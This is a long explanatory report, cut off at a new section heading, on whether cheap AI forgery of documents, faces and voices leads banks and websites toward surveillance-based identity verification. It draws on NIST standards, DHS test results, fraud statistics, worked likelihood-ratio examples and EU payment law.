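# Does AI forgery push societies toward surveillance to verify that people are real?

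## What it means to verify a person online

Online verification is how an organisation checks who it is dealing with at a distance, and whether they are a real person. Banks do it before they open accounts, governments before they pay benefits, and some websites before they let a newcomer post or buy. The usual evidence is a photograph of a document, a face on a camera, a voice on the phone, or behaviour that looks human. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, can imitate all of these cheaply. Organisations that stop trusting this evidence will need some other sign that a person is real. One prediction is that they will turn to surveillance, using commercial records of people's lives, profiles of how people type and move, and compulsory identity checks. This report examines whether AI forgery pushes societies that way, and how strongly.

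When a woman in Britain applies on her phone for a bank account with Revolut, a company that runs its banking through an app, the company must make a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that the law requires financial firms to carry out on new customers. She types in her name, address and date of birth, photographs her passport and submits a picture or video of her face. Revolut's *Customer Privacy Notice* (2026) lists further steps that she doesn't see. The company exchanges her details with credit reference agencies, which compile people's borrowing histories. It also records the identifiers of her phone and the way she scrolls and types, and gives her a risk score.

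### Five questions a verifier may ask

A verifier is the bank, website or agency that asks for proof. Revolut needs to know which particular person an applicant is, and establishing that is identity verification in the strict sense. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, lists some situations that call for it: access to sensitive government services, financial transactions where regulation requires it, and dangerous actions such as changing how much water a dam releases.

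Most websites don't need as much security as critical infrastructure does. A discussion forum that wants to keep out automated accounts only needs to know whether a user is a person. Checking this is called personhood verification. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that document and face checks often go too far here, because they establish who is behind an account when the service only needs to know that the user is a person.

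A shop that gives each newcomer one free trial needs to check something different, whether this person has already signed up. Knowing that a user is human doesn't settle it, since one human can open fifty accounts. Other verifiers need to know whether this is the same person as last time. A password can confirm this without a name, and so can a face. Under Revolut's *Credit Selfie Check Information Notice*, a customer who applies for credit takes a new selfie, which the company compares with the one from sign-up. Finally, a verifier may care about a single attribute, most often age. Adler and colleagues point out that cryptographers have had designs since the 1980s for credentials that prove one such fact and reveal nothing else.

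These questions are easier to answer separately than everyday practice suggests. A passport check answers nearly all of them at once, so even a verifier that needs to know very little has a reason to ask for the passport, and then holds a name, a birth date and a face that it didn't need.

### The anatomy of a remote check

Temoshok and colleagues divide an identity check into three tasks: picking out one individual from the population, confirming that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. An automated check by phone does this in roughly five steps, each of which leaves data behind.

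Verification starts with an identity document. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the text, compares the machine-readable strip with the printed details and checks that a physical card is in front of the camera. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, an automated document reader may accept up to one in ten false documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. Revolut collects a copy of the document. Sometimes a contractor sees the document before the verifier does. According to the *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice*, a company called iProov carries out the check for the British government's sign-in service and sends back the outcome with the document's details. If the document is a driving licence, the driver licensing agency then compares it with its own records.

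Next, software reduces the selfie to a set of measurements and compares them with the photograph on the document. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. A liveness check tests whether the face before the camera belongs to a live person and not a picture, mask or video, and NIST requires that fewer than 7 in 100 impostor attempts succeed. A forger can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds false video into the system. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which replaced a 2017 version, added controls against injection. Verifiers must now look for signs such as a virtual camera or an emulated phone. NIST concedes that liveness checks and live capture of documents don't stop every injection attack.

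Several parties may end up with an image of the customer's face. Monzo, another British app bank, told customers in *Why we ask you to take a video selfie* (2019) that it keeps the sign-up video on the account in case it has to verify them again, for instance after they forget a PIN. Australia's Commonwealth Bank keeps the selfie for a "fraud watchlist" so that no later applicant can use the same face. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase warns customers that the verification vendors it hires are themselves data controllers, meaning that they decide, within the law, how to process the data. Those vendors may also derive new data from a customer's face to prevent fraud.

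The third step is to check the applicant's details against existing records. Commonwealth Bank sends the applicant's name, address and date of birth to credit reporting bodies, which report how closely the details match their records. It also sends identity information to verification partners, some of them outside Australia, which may record, use and disclose it under their own policies. Lookups also add to the records that later verifiers will consult. Monzo, for example, exchanges details with the agencies TransUnion, Experian and Equifax at sign-up and for as long as the customer stays, including which accounts the person has and how much money goes into them.

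Fraud databases work in a similar way, but the consequences are harsher. Cifas, which runs Britain's National Fraud Database, tells applicants that fraud prevention agencies can hold data for up to six years on anyone they consider a fraud or money-laundering risk. Revolut warns that such a record could lead other companies to deny a person services, financing or employment.

Meanwhile the bank's software examines the phone. Whenever someone uses its website or apps, Revolut collects the internet address, a unique device identifier, the time zone, the types of apps on the phone and whether the user connects through a virtual private network. Enough of these traits together make a device fingerprint, a set of hardware and software characteristics that identifies a phone or browser. NIST recommends fingerprinting, along with checks on how long a phone account has existed and whether the number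 has recently moved to a new device. ANZ, a bank in New Zealand, also records how customers swipe, scroll and type, to check that the right person is using the device and to detect fraud. Judging who or what a user is from such habits is called behavioural profiling, and unlike photographing the passport, it continues after the account is open.

In the last step, software combines the signals into a risk score, which the company uses to accept the applicant, refuse her or ask for more information. Revolut makes some of these decisions without initial human input, and so does Monzo when it decides whether to offer an account. Both let a customer ask for a human review of an automated decision that significantly affects her. But Revolut says it can't always share the details of its fraud checks, so a refused applicant may not learn which signal counted against her. After a customer leaves,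 Revolut generally keeps her data for up to seven years and Monzo for ten.

### Sybil attacks, and uniqueness without a name

A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many people. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, introduced the term in a study of peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work with nobody in charge. Such a network may protect a file by storing copies on several independent machines, but if one machine is secretly posing as all of them, there is only one copy and the protection is lost.

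Douceur then considered how a computer on the network could tell, without outside help, that two others are distinct. Its only direct method is to set them a task that one machine could not do alone. But an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as a hundred members. The tests must also happen all at once, or the attacker can pass under one name, free up its resources and pass again under the next. The network cannot rely on accepted members to vouch for newcomers, because a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of further fakes. Douceur concluded that without a trusted central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system meets.

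This needs some care when applied to people instead of computers, but it fits closely. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks a visitor to pick out distorted letters or traffic lights, is a resource test for human attention. It slowed attackers down while attention was expensive. Once software can solve the puzzles, an attacker can get as many solutions as he can pay for, and ρ has no obvious upper limit.

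The result means that an authority must vouch for one account per person, but it doesn't have to tell anyone the person's name. Adler and colleagues give the example of an anonymous forum that offers one verified account to each holder of a personhood credential. This is a digital credential, limited to one per person per issuer, that proves only that its holder is a person. A member whom the forum bans can't come back under a new name, and the forum never learns who the member was. Social networks, online polls and giveaways have a similar need to count each person only once. If they ask for passports to do this, people have to reveal their identities as well.

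### The claim, link by link

Surveillance-based verification means proof that depends on continuing collection of data about a person, where others hold the data and can reuse it for other purposes. An official who looks at a passport and hands it back has verified someone's identity without surveillance in this sense. A match against a credit file qualifies because the agency holds the file, which grows for as long as the person borrows, and the data can be reused. Revolut lists identity checks, debt recovery and, for customers who allow it, tailored credit offers among its uses of agency data. Behavioural profiling also qualifies when the verifier keeps the profile and can use it for other purposes. A selfie falls somewhere in between, because it is collected once but can be kept in a watchlist or a vendor's fraud database and reused long afterwards.

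"Surveillance" is a neutral term here. These records help catch thieves, and a bank that ignored them would expose its customers to fraud. The question is whether AI forgery makes societies rely on them much more than they otherwise would. Adler and colleagues raise a similar concern, writing that without better alternatives, institutions might build identity systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of their digital activity.

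As a causal claim, it has five links:

1. Forgery gets cheap. Convincing documents, faces, voices and online behaviour cost so little that fraudsters can use them in bulk.
2. Old evidence fails. Photographs, selfies and puzzles stop separating real people from fakes well enough to rely on, even after defenders improve their detectors.
3. Verifiers turn to records and behaviour. They choose these over the alternatives, such as a branch visit, a document with a cryptographic chip or a personhood credential.
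4. The practice spreads from banks, which have to identify their customers anyway, to services that never used to ask.
5. It proves hard to reverse. The data, the contracts and the habits outlast the threat that justified them.

A five-step prediction like this is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole prediction would have about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If only some of the steps hold, a smaller change could still happen. For example, banks could come to rely heavily on behavioural data while the rest of the internet carries on much as before.

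Some identity checks would have happened without AI forgery, so its role can also be overstated. Financial firms check identity because the law requires it, and governments have their own reasons for wanting to know who is online. Monzo was already storing sign-up videos in 2019, before ordinary fraudsters could make convincing AI video. National Australia Bank's *How banking safely starts with a selfie* (2025) announces selfie checks for new online customers and gives the example of criminals using documents stolen from the dark web or from someone's letter box. Selfie checks are a sensible response to that older kind of fraud even without deepfakes.

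## How good and how cheap AI forgery has become

Fake identity documents were cheap before image generators could produce convincing ones. An underground website called OnlyFake sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, describes the pictures as AI-generated. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) suspects instead that the site inserted new details into fixed templates and used AI at most for extras such as portraits and signatures. Image files from a similar site carried traces of ordinary editing software.

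So AI has entered a trade that already existed. What it adds depends on what the forger is trying to fake.

### Documents

Vinogradov's experiments, from January 2026, come close to what an unskilled forger would try. He used publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Google's Nano Banana, without any extra training, and inspected the results as a document examiner would. When he asked for a card from scratch, the generators produced garbled text and odd decorations, such as bears on Californian driving licences. They did better when he asked them to place a clean template in a realistic photograph or replace the portrait on a card. They kept the layout and colours but smoothed over security patterns and distorted tiny lettering, and their imitations of laser-engraved portraits looked like greyscale digital photos.

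Real cards get their texture from engraving, special inks and several kinds of printing. Vinogradov concludes that generators pose a limited threat to verifiers that inspect material and texture. This is one examiner's judgement. He gives no error rates and didn't test the images on a working verification system. He also warns that a blurred or badly lit photograph hides the details an examiner needs, and that some verifiers seem to check little beyond general appearance.

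Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying account in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators released up to October 2026. Developers now advertise generators that can write legible text in many languages and edit one part of a picture through conversation. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and keeps five people looking the same from one picture to the next. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and run it on their own machine, where no company moderates its use. In April 2026 journalists at two Chinese news outlets replaced portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents by typing requests. Wu and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and they point out that advertised features and press trials don't show how reliably the tools work.

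Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to have AI rewrite text fields on identity cards. The letters came out right in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali ones, so the same tool can forge one country's documents well and another's very badly. They also made 140 synthetic cards from public layouts, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices. Nine publicly available detectors, including general models such as GPT-5, missed between 24% and 37% of these fakes when tested on a mix of fake and genuine documents. When the detectors were made strict enough to let only 1% of the fakes through, every one of them rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

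These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vinogradov asked whether a forgery would satisfy an expert with a sharp image, while Das and colleagues measured whether software could spot one in a phone photograph. A card that would not fool the expert could still get past the software. Generating a card from nothing is also harder than altering a real layout, which keeps most of the genuine design. Wu and colleagues cover newer generators than Vinogradov did, and rely on what the generators' developers advertise.

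Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that detection is weak outside identity cards too. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used the same generators to remake 545 photographs of paper documents, such as receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs. They set six detectors to accept 95% of real images. The best one caught 73% of the remade ordinary photographs but only 59% of the remade documents. Much of a page is blank, so the traces a generator leaves cluster around the text, and a detector that examines a blank patch finds little. Most detectors did little better than chance on documents from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI generator.

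Many documents have no security features. A lender often receives a bank statement as a PDF, with no hologram to inspect. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, took 47 genuine financial documents from one consenting person and had AI agents swap in the names, addresses and account numbers of three invented applicants. Three people with loan-review experience each checked one applicant's files, without knowing that anything was false. Of their 132 judgements, only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that the edits justified. All 14 came from numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that changed within one statement, and none came from how an edit looked.

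The test used only three reviewers, and it included no untouched files, so it doesn't measure how often such reviewers suspect honest applicants. The work also comes from Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection and benefits if human review looks weak. Still, the editing tool left mismatched numbers in many of the files, and the reviewers missed most of those.

People who are looking for fakes also mistake real images for synthetic ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people on the kinds of images offered as legal evidence. Participants called genuine receipts synthetic in 51.3% of cases, often pointing to creases and warping, which real receipts have. They also missed 43.1% of the synthetic pictures of damaged appliances. If a verifier tells its staff to be more suspicious, they will wrongly doubt some customers whose paperwork is crumpled but genuine.

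### Faces

To pass a live check, a fake face must look right and turn or blink when the app asks, without a visible delay. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into a live check. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial movement well. Two had special features for difficult lighting, but these features worked mainly on still or pre-recorded material.

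The researchers took these findings from the tools' own websites and documentation and didn't run the software. Sellers may exaggerate, so fewer than five may work as described. But the collection ended in April 2025, and newer tools are probably better. Most of the 17 tools were for entertainment, such as memes and live streams.

The study also covered eight tools for injection attacks, ranging from free to about $3,000. Most struggled to stay in sync with random prompts. They sometimes got past checks that run in a web browser but generally failed against checks in apps that also test for tampering with the phone. The researchers judged that most of the eight couldn't reliably beat modern systems, though they expected that barrier to weaken soon. They didn't try the tools against every commercial product.

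The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public tests of these checks, at a facility in Maryland. The trade news site Biometric Update describes the first series in *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 real American identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It published no detailed results, but it recommended that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST's one-in-ten limit follows that recommendation. The liveness tests involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attempts to fool the systems. Four of 21 systems stopped every attempt. The median system missed 2% of attempts with screens and printed photographs, and the worst missed 88%.

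DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), with pass marks that it called thresholds.

| RIVR test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a document is genuine | 7 | 2 accepted few enough fakes, and 1 of those also refused few enough genuine cards |
| Matching a selfie to the document | 16 | 10 met all thresholds |
| Liveness, where the user must do something | 6 | 3 let few enough attacks through |
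| Liveness, from an image alone | 12 | 1 let few enough attacks through |

Document checking did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives error rates for several anonymous systems. One refused only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine card. The vendor Microblink reports on its website that its system accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine cards, so a good result was possible.

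Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that face matching went much better. Liveness detection fell in between. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the best system that needed only an image, made by Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of real users.

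These tests don't measure what AI adds. A DHS forensic laboratory helped supply the fake cards, and nothing in the published accounts suggests it made them with AI. The liveness tests covered objects held up to a camera, such as masks and printed photographs, but not injected video. Many document checkers therefore already fail against conventional forgeries. A forger who faces one of these checkers doesn't need a better fake, so AI's main contribution may be to let more people make fakes that pass.

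Vendors could make their systems stricter in response, but that would increase false rejections, where a check refuses a genuine person. These are already common outside good conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study with a DHS co-author, tested nine commercial liveness systems on 634 volunteers with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of real people. In office lighting with staff to help, seven of the nine kept false rejections under 3% on every phone. Only four did when volunteers took their own selfies, and only one did in dim light.

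### Voices and invented people

Criminals have used cloned voices for years. Vinogradov cites a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained a $243,000 transfer. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 scheme against Fideuram, an Italian wealth manager, in which criminals combined cloned voices of executives with faked message threads. The voices and messages made each other more believable. These cases show that voice cloning can work but not how often it does, and the DHS tests didn't include voices.

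Joining a voice to a face takes more effort. None of the 17 face-swapping tools could clone a voice, though three offered simpler features, such as matching lip movements to a recording. A forger who wanted a convincing video call would therefore need separate voice software. A phone call avoids that problem because the listener sees no face. The Fideuram scheme targeted a company's staff rather than a verification system, so better liveness checks would not have helped.

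A fake persona can combine several of these forgeries. World Economic Forum researchers report that fraudsters who try to open accounts remotely combine a stolen or forged document with matching face-swapped video. Image generators that work from reference pictures can show the same invented person in many settings. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between several pictures is weak evidence when all could come from the same references. AI agents that imitate human browsing could add a plausible pattern of clicks.

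The hard part of forging a set of documents is making them agree with each other. Each page of the paperwork for Ren and colleagues' three applicants looked consistent, but some numbers differed between documents. Reviewers raised a justified concern about only five of the 78 files that contradicted only another file in the package. Software that compared the numbers would presumably have done better, but honest applicants' documents can also differ because they have several accounts and old addresses, and nobody measured how many honest applicants it would flag.

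An invented person also has no history in other people's records. A forger can change the applicant's copy of a bank statement but not the bank's, so Ren and colleagues suggest that lenders get records from the issuer when a decision depends on them.

### How much fraud it causes

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

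This is probably an undercount. Victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and good forgeries are hard to notice. Many victims never complain to the FBI. When a criminal opens an account with a forged passport, the loser is often a bank, which may write off the money without filing a complaint. Some complaints may inflate the count, though, by mentioning AI only because a fake investment scheme advertised an AI trading program, which is fraud but not forgery.

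Das and colleagues cite an estimate that identity fraud of all kinds cost about $27 billion in the United States in 2024, with 18 million victims. That estimate and the FBI's figure for AI losses cover different years and overlap only partly. Even so, the FBI's figure would have to be several times too low for AI to account for a large part of identity fraud.

Companies that sell verification publish far more dramatic numbers. World Economic Forum researchers quote iProov, which reported a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio, which reported an 88% rise in 2025. Both firms make money when customers fear such attacks. The percentages are also hard to interpret without starting numbers, since a 783% rise could be from 100 attacks to 883 or from 100,000 to 883,000. The counts include only attacks that the company caught, so they grow when it improves its detector or signs up more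 clients, even if criminals do nothing new.

Digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud that Entrust, which sells identity checks, detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Wu and colleagues note that this is a share of what one company caught, and that it doesn't separate AI from ordinary image editing. Das and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of Indian organisations called their know-your-customer (KYC) systems inadequate against AI-generated documents. Experian, which sells identity data and fraud checks, was one of the two companies behind the survey.

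The vendors may well be right that attacks are rising, since better and cheaper tools have probably had some effect. But their numbers are poor evidence of how large the problem is. The FBI's data, though incomplete, suggest that AI forgery was still a small part of reported internet crime in 2025.

### What is cheap and what is still hard

The evidence that forgery has become cheap is strongest for pictures of documents. A person with no editing skill can now change a name or a portrait by describing the change, at least in English, and AI agents can alter a whole folder of bank statements. Real-time face swaps that could reach a live check existed by 2025, but they were rare, and the tools for feeding them in were unreliable. Enough frauds have succeeded with cloned voices to show that cloning works, but they don't show what it costs or how often people fall for it.

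Physical cards remain difficult to forge. Vinogradov reports that Singapore's financial regulator advises firms to ask for a short video of the customer tilting the document, which shows whether its hologram behaves like a real one. The chip in a modern passport is even harder to imitate. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that the chip can supply the holder's photograph and details with the issuing authority's digital signature, which the verifier checks against that authority's public key. No image generator can produce that signature. However, Das and colleagues note that chips need a suitable reader and don't suit many remote checks, and that criminals can sometimes misuse a genuine chip.

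Each generation of software makes it easier to copy a document's appearance. *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper on producing test images for verification systems, compared two OpenAI models using the same sample card and request. GPT-4o lost part of the template, while GPT-Image-1 replaced all the personal details correctly. Both got the fonts wrong. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.5, which it advertises as having better text and more precise edits.

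Detectors are improving too. In the test by Das and colleagues, general models with no training for the task made fewer errors than the specialised detectors. When detectors were set to miss fakes as often as they rejected genuine cards, GPT-5 was wrong about 14% of the time and the best specialised detector about 29%. Stronger general models than GPT-5 already exist, but it is uncertain whether they will keep up with the generators, and a verifier that relies on them to do so must keep buying new detectors. A better image generator doesn't help a forger fake a chip's signature or the bank's own copy of a statement, because neither depends on how anything looks.

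## Why cheaper forgery can lead to more data collection

A verifier that can't trust pictures will want evidence that a forger can't alter, and much of that evidence consists of records of people's lives. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) imagined a time when anyone could cheaply produce video of a person doing something they never did, and neither software nor the law could reliably expose it. People who could prove where they had been and what they had said would then be safer than people who couldn't, and companies would see a chance to profit by selling that proof. Chesney and Citron predicted "immutable life logs", services that track a customer's movements, surroundings and perhaps conversations, and store the data so that nobody can change it later. A politician shown taking a bribe in a fake video could use these certified records to prove they were somewhere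 else.

They doubted that many individuals would accept such tracking. Employers seemed more likely to buy it, because a log that clears an employee of a false accusation also shows the employer what the employee was doing. They urged caution, since the company storing the logs would be tempted to sell access and the police would want to search them. The idea of using tracking as an alibi predates deepfakes. Scott Peppet, another law professor, observed in *The Quantified Self Making the Personal Public* (The Health Care Blog, 2011) that people who stream their location to friends can prove an alibi more easily.

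A life log protects a person against false accusations, but banks want protection against false customers, and websites against large numbers of fake users. Adler and colleagues' warning about invasive identity systems covers these cases. They argue that spam filters and blocklists have coped with fake accounts so far partly because attackers needed human labour, which limited the number and quality of the fakes. AI may remove that limit. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the economic reason, arguing that many procedures in banks, courts and newsrooms worked because certain proofs were expensive to fake. When those proofs become cheap to fake, everyone has to spend more to establish the same facts, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

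None of these predictions gives the size of the effect. Arithmetic can help show how much new evidence a verifier would need and which kinds would be enough.

### How much new evidence a verifier needs

Suppose one in every 100 people who apply to a bank is a fraudster, and the bank's document check passes 98% of genuine applicants and 2% of fraudsters. The check's likelihood ratio is 98 divided by 2, or 49, which means that a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is genuine by 49. Those odds start at 99 to 1, so a pass raises them to 4,851 to 1, and about one accepted applicant in 4,850 is a fraudster.

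If forgeries improve until forgers pass 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 98 ÷ 70, or 1.4, and about one in 140 accepted applicants is a fraud. Genuine customers notice no difference, since 98% of them still pass, but the bank accepts about 35 times as many frauds as before.

To regain its old confidence, the bank needs further evidence with a ratio of 35 (49 ÷ 1.4). A long independent record, such as ten years of loans and bills, could supply it if 90% of genuine applicants match the record and only 2.6% of forgers do. If 85% of genuine applicants can present a passport chip with a valid government signature and a photograph that matches their face, and 0.1% of forgers can, the chip's ratio is 850.

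| Checks that an applicant must pass | Genuine people who pass | Forgers who pass | Frauds among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check, before forgery improves | 98% | 2% | 1 in 4,850 |
| Document check, after forgery improves | 98% | 70% | 1 in 140 |
| The weakened check and a long record | 88% | 1.8% | 1 in 4,800 |
| The weakened check and a signed chip | 83% | 0.07% | 1 in 118,000 |

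All these figures are illustrative, and 70% is a pessimistic guess. But real document checks can be weak even without AI. In the DHS tests, the system that accepted 13.8% of fakes had a ratio of about 7, which would leave about one fraud per 700 accepted applicants.

The last two rows of the table assume that the two checks are independent, meaning that forgers who pass the document check are no more likely than other forgers to pass the second check, and that the same is true of genuine people. Identity theft breaks this assumption, because a forger who puts their own face on a stolen name and address will have details that match the victim's record. If one forger in ten does this, about 12% of forgers pass the record check, its ratio drops from 35 to about 7, and roughly one accepted applicant in 1,000 is a fraud. The bank then has a reason to ask for something else that ties the applicant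 to the record, such as a phone that has long belonged to the person of that name.

The calculation also assumes that the share of frauds among applicants stays at 1%, but cheap forgery may lead more people to attempt fraud. If 5% of applicants were frauds, the weakened check would let through one fraud for every 28 people accepted, and a record with a ratio of 35 would no longer be enough.

### Why verifiers choose records anyway

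In this example the chip is about 25 times as strong as the record, so a bank that chooses the record probably does so for convenience. The record already exists, because lenders and phone companies report to credit agencies for their own reasons. Checking it requires nothing of the applicant, whereas reading a chip means finding the passport and holding it against a suitable phone, and some customers give up at each extra step. The bank pays a fee for the lookup, while the applicant bears the risk of a leak, a wrong entry or a later use that they never expected. Economists call this an externality, and it makes records look better to the bank than they are for everyone taken together.

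Data from an online labour market offer something close to a test of whether people turn to records when other evidence becomes easy to produce. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, where businesses hire people for short remote jobs, gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from the months around the launch. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely fitted the job. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers. The correlation between being contacted and the worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, rose by 22%.

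This supports the prediction that people who lose one kind of evidence rely more on records. But the employers were judging applicants' skill and didn't doubt that they were real. They also collected no new data, since the site already calculated the scores and ranked applications by them. Total hiring didn't change, so employers who trusted the letters less didn't leave the market. Instead, they gave more weight to existing records, which likely disadvantaged newcomers who had none.

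The record wasn't a good replacement either. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate each worker's ability. Reputation and other traits visible to employers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that the letters had helped to reveal. In the paper's simulation of a market without informative letters, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Verifiers may therefore turn to records that restore little of the information they have lost. Records are more useful to a bank, because a ten-year credit history is better evidence that someone exists than a star rating is that they can program.

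### Who pays for the fraud

A verifier can also accept more fraud. Among 10,000 applicants to the bank in the example, adding the record check would stop about 68 forgers but also turn away about 970 genuine people, or about 14 for each forger. If each fraud costs the bank €1,000 and each genuine customer is worth more than about €70, the bank loses money by refusing everyone without a record. It would do better to accept the fraud or offer those people another way to prove they are genuine.

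Laws that make banks pay for fraud change this calculation. If each fraud costs the bank €5,000 instead, the record check pays for itself unless a genuine customer is worth more than about €350. European law has been moving toward making banks pay. *Payment services* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer of a Polish bank who followed a fraudulent link and typed her login details into a copy of the bank's website. A thief took about €700, and the bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. It can then sue the customer, but must prove the negligence.

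The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation goes further. It would require a bank to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank, unless the bank had good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. The rule would not cover scams in which the caller poses as a relative or a police officer. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the regulation on 1 December 2026 and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

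A separate article on monitoring matters more for data collection. Under the text that the Council of the European Union (2026) published in April, the payer's bank must check each payment for signs of fraud before sending it, and the recipient's bank must do the same before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show that both checks were done, it must refund the payment. The checks may draw on past payments, device identifiers, internet addresses and the customer's typical behaviour. A bank can therefore protect itself by monitoring its customers and keeping proof that it did. *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring* (Nonnemann, 2026) traces these rules to a sharp rise in scams that manipulate people into authorising payments. Cloned voices may make such scams more convincing, but a faked caller number and a persuasive human are often enough, so AI is at most part of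 the cause.

The rules mainly concern existing account holders, but they may also affect new customers. A recipient's bank that fails to monitor must compensate the payer's bank, so recipients' banks will want to know who is opening the accounts that receive stolen money.

Online platforms would face narrower liability. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, they would have to repay banks for refunds if they had failed to remove fraudulent content after being told about it. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* quotes CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, which objects that this risks conflicting with the EU's ban on general monitoring. The agreed text expressly rules out a general duty to monitor. Because platforms would pay only after ignoring a warning, they would have more reason to respond to warnings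 than to watch every user.

### How refusing comes to look suspicious

People may also volunteer their data, without a verifier collecting it. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), Peppet explains how this can become compulsory in practice even when the law lets everyone refuse. He uses an example from economics in which a seller has a closed crate of oranges. The buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100, and that the law punishes lying but allows silence. A seller with 100 oranges says so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, then the seller with 98, and so on down to the seller with one. The law never requires sellers to disclose, but they all do because the buyer would otherwise assume they had fewer oranges.

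Peppet saw the same logic in a plan to install iris scanners across León, Mexico, at banks, clinics and cash machines. An executive of the scanner company expected everyone to join eventually, because opting out puts "more of a flag on you".

The likelihood ratio shows why declining to share data becomes stronger evidence of fraud as fewer genuine people decline. Suppose that the bank with the weakened document check invites applicants to share their phone's location history, and that 90% of forgers decline because they have nothing genuine to show. If 30% of genuine applicants also decline, about one in 47 of the people who decline is a fraud. If sharing becomes common and only 2% of genuine applicants decline, about one in four is. The bank then has a much stronger reason to turn away a person who declines because they value privacy, even though that person has done nothing different.

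Unraveling often stops partway. Peppet lists four reasons, all of which apply to proof of identity:

- **Disclosure can be too expensive.** If sharing a record takes money or effort, many honest people won't bother, and silence means little.
- **Some people have nothing to disclose.** A seller who has never counted the oranges can't prove it. Likewise, a bank can't easily tell a person who has no record from one who is hiding it.
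- **The other side may not draw the bad inference.** Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of fatty salad dressings left them off, and shoppers couldn't tell the moderately fatty from the very fatty.
- **Social norms can hold people back.** When American colleges made test scores optional, some Black and female applicants with reasonable scores withheld them, perhaps because they thought the test unfair.

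Peppet thought most of these limits would do little to protect privacy, since costs were falling and firms such as insurers know what to infer when people don't disclose information. But people with nothing to disclose may matter more for proof of identity than he expected. If one genuine applicant in ten has no long record, a bank that treats the lack of one as a sign of fraud will lose many good customers.

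Peppet argues that laws against asking for information rarely help, because people with good answers volunteer them. Forbidding people to disclose is hard to justify. He puts most hope in rules against using the information, such as the 2008 American law that bars health insurers from using genetic test results. Congress debated that law for more than a decade, which suggests that such rules are hard to pass.

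### Replies that need little data

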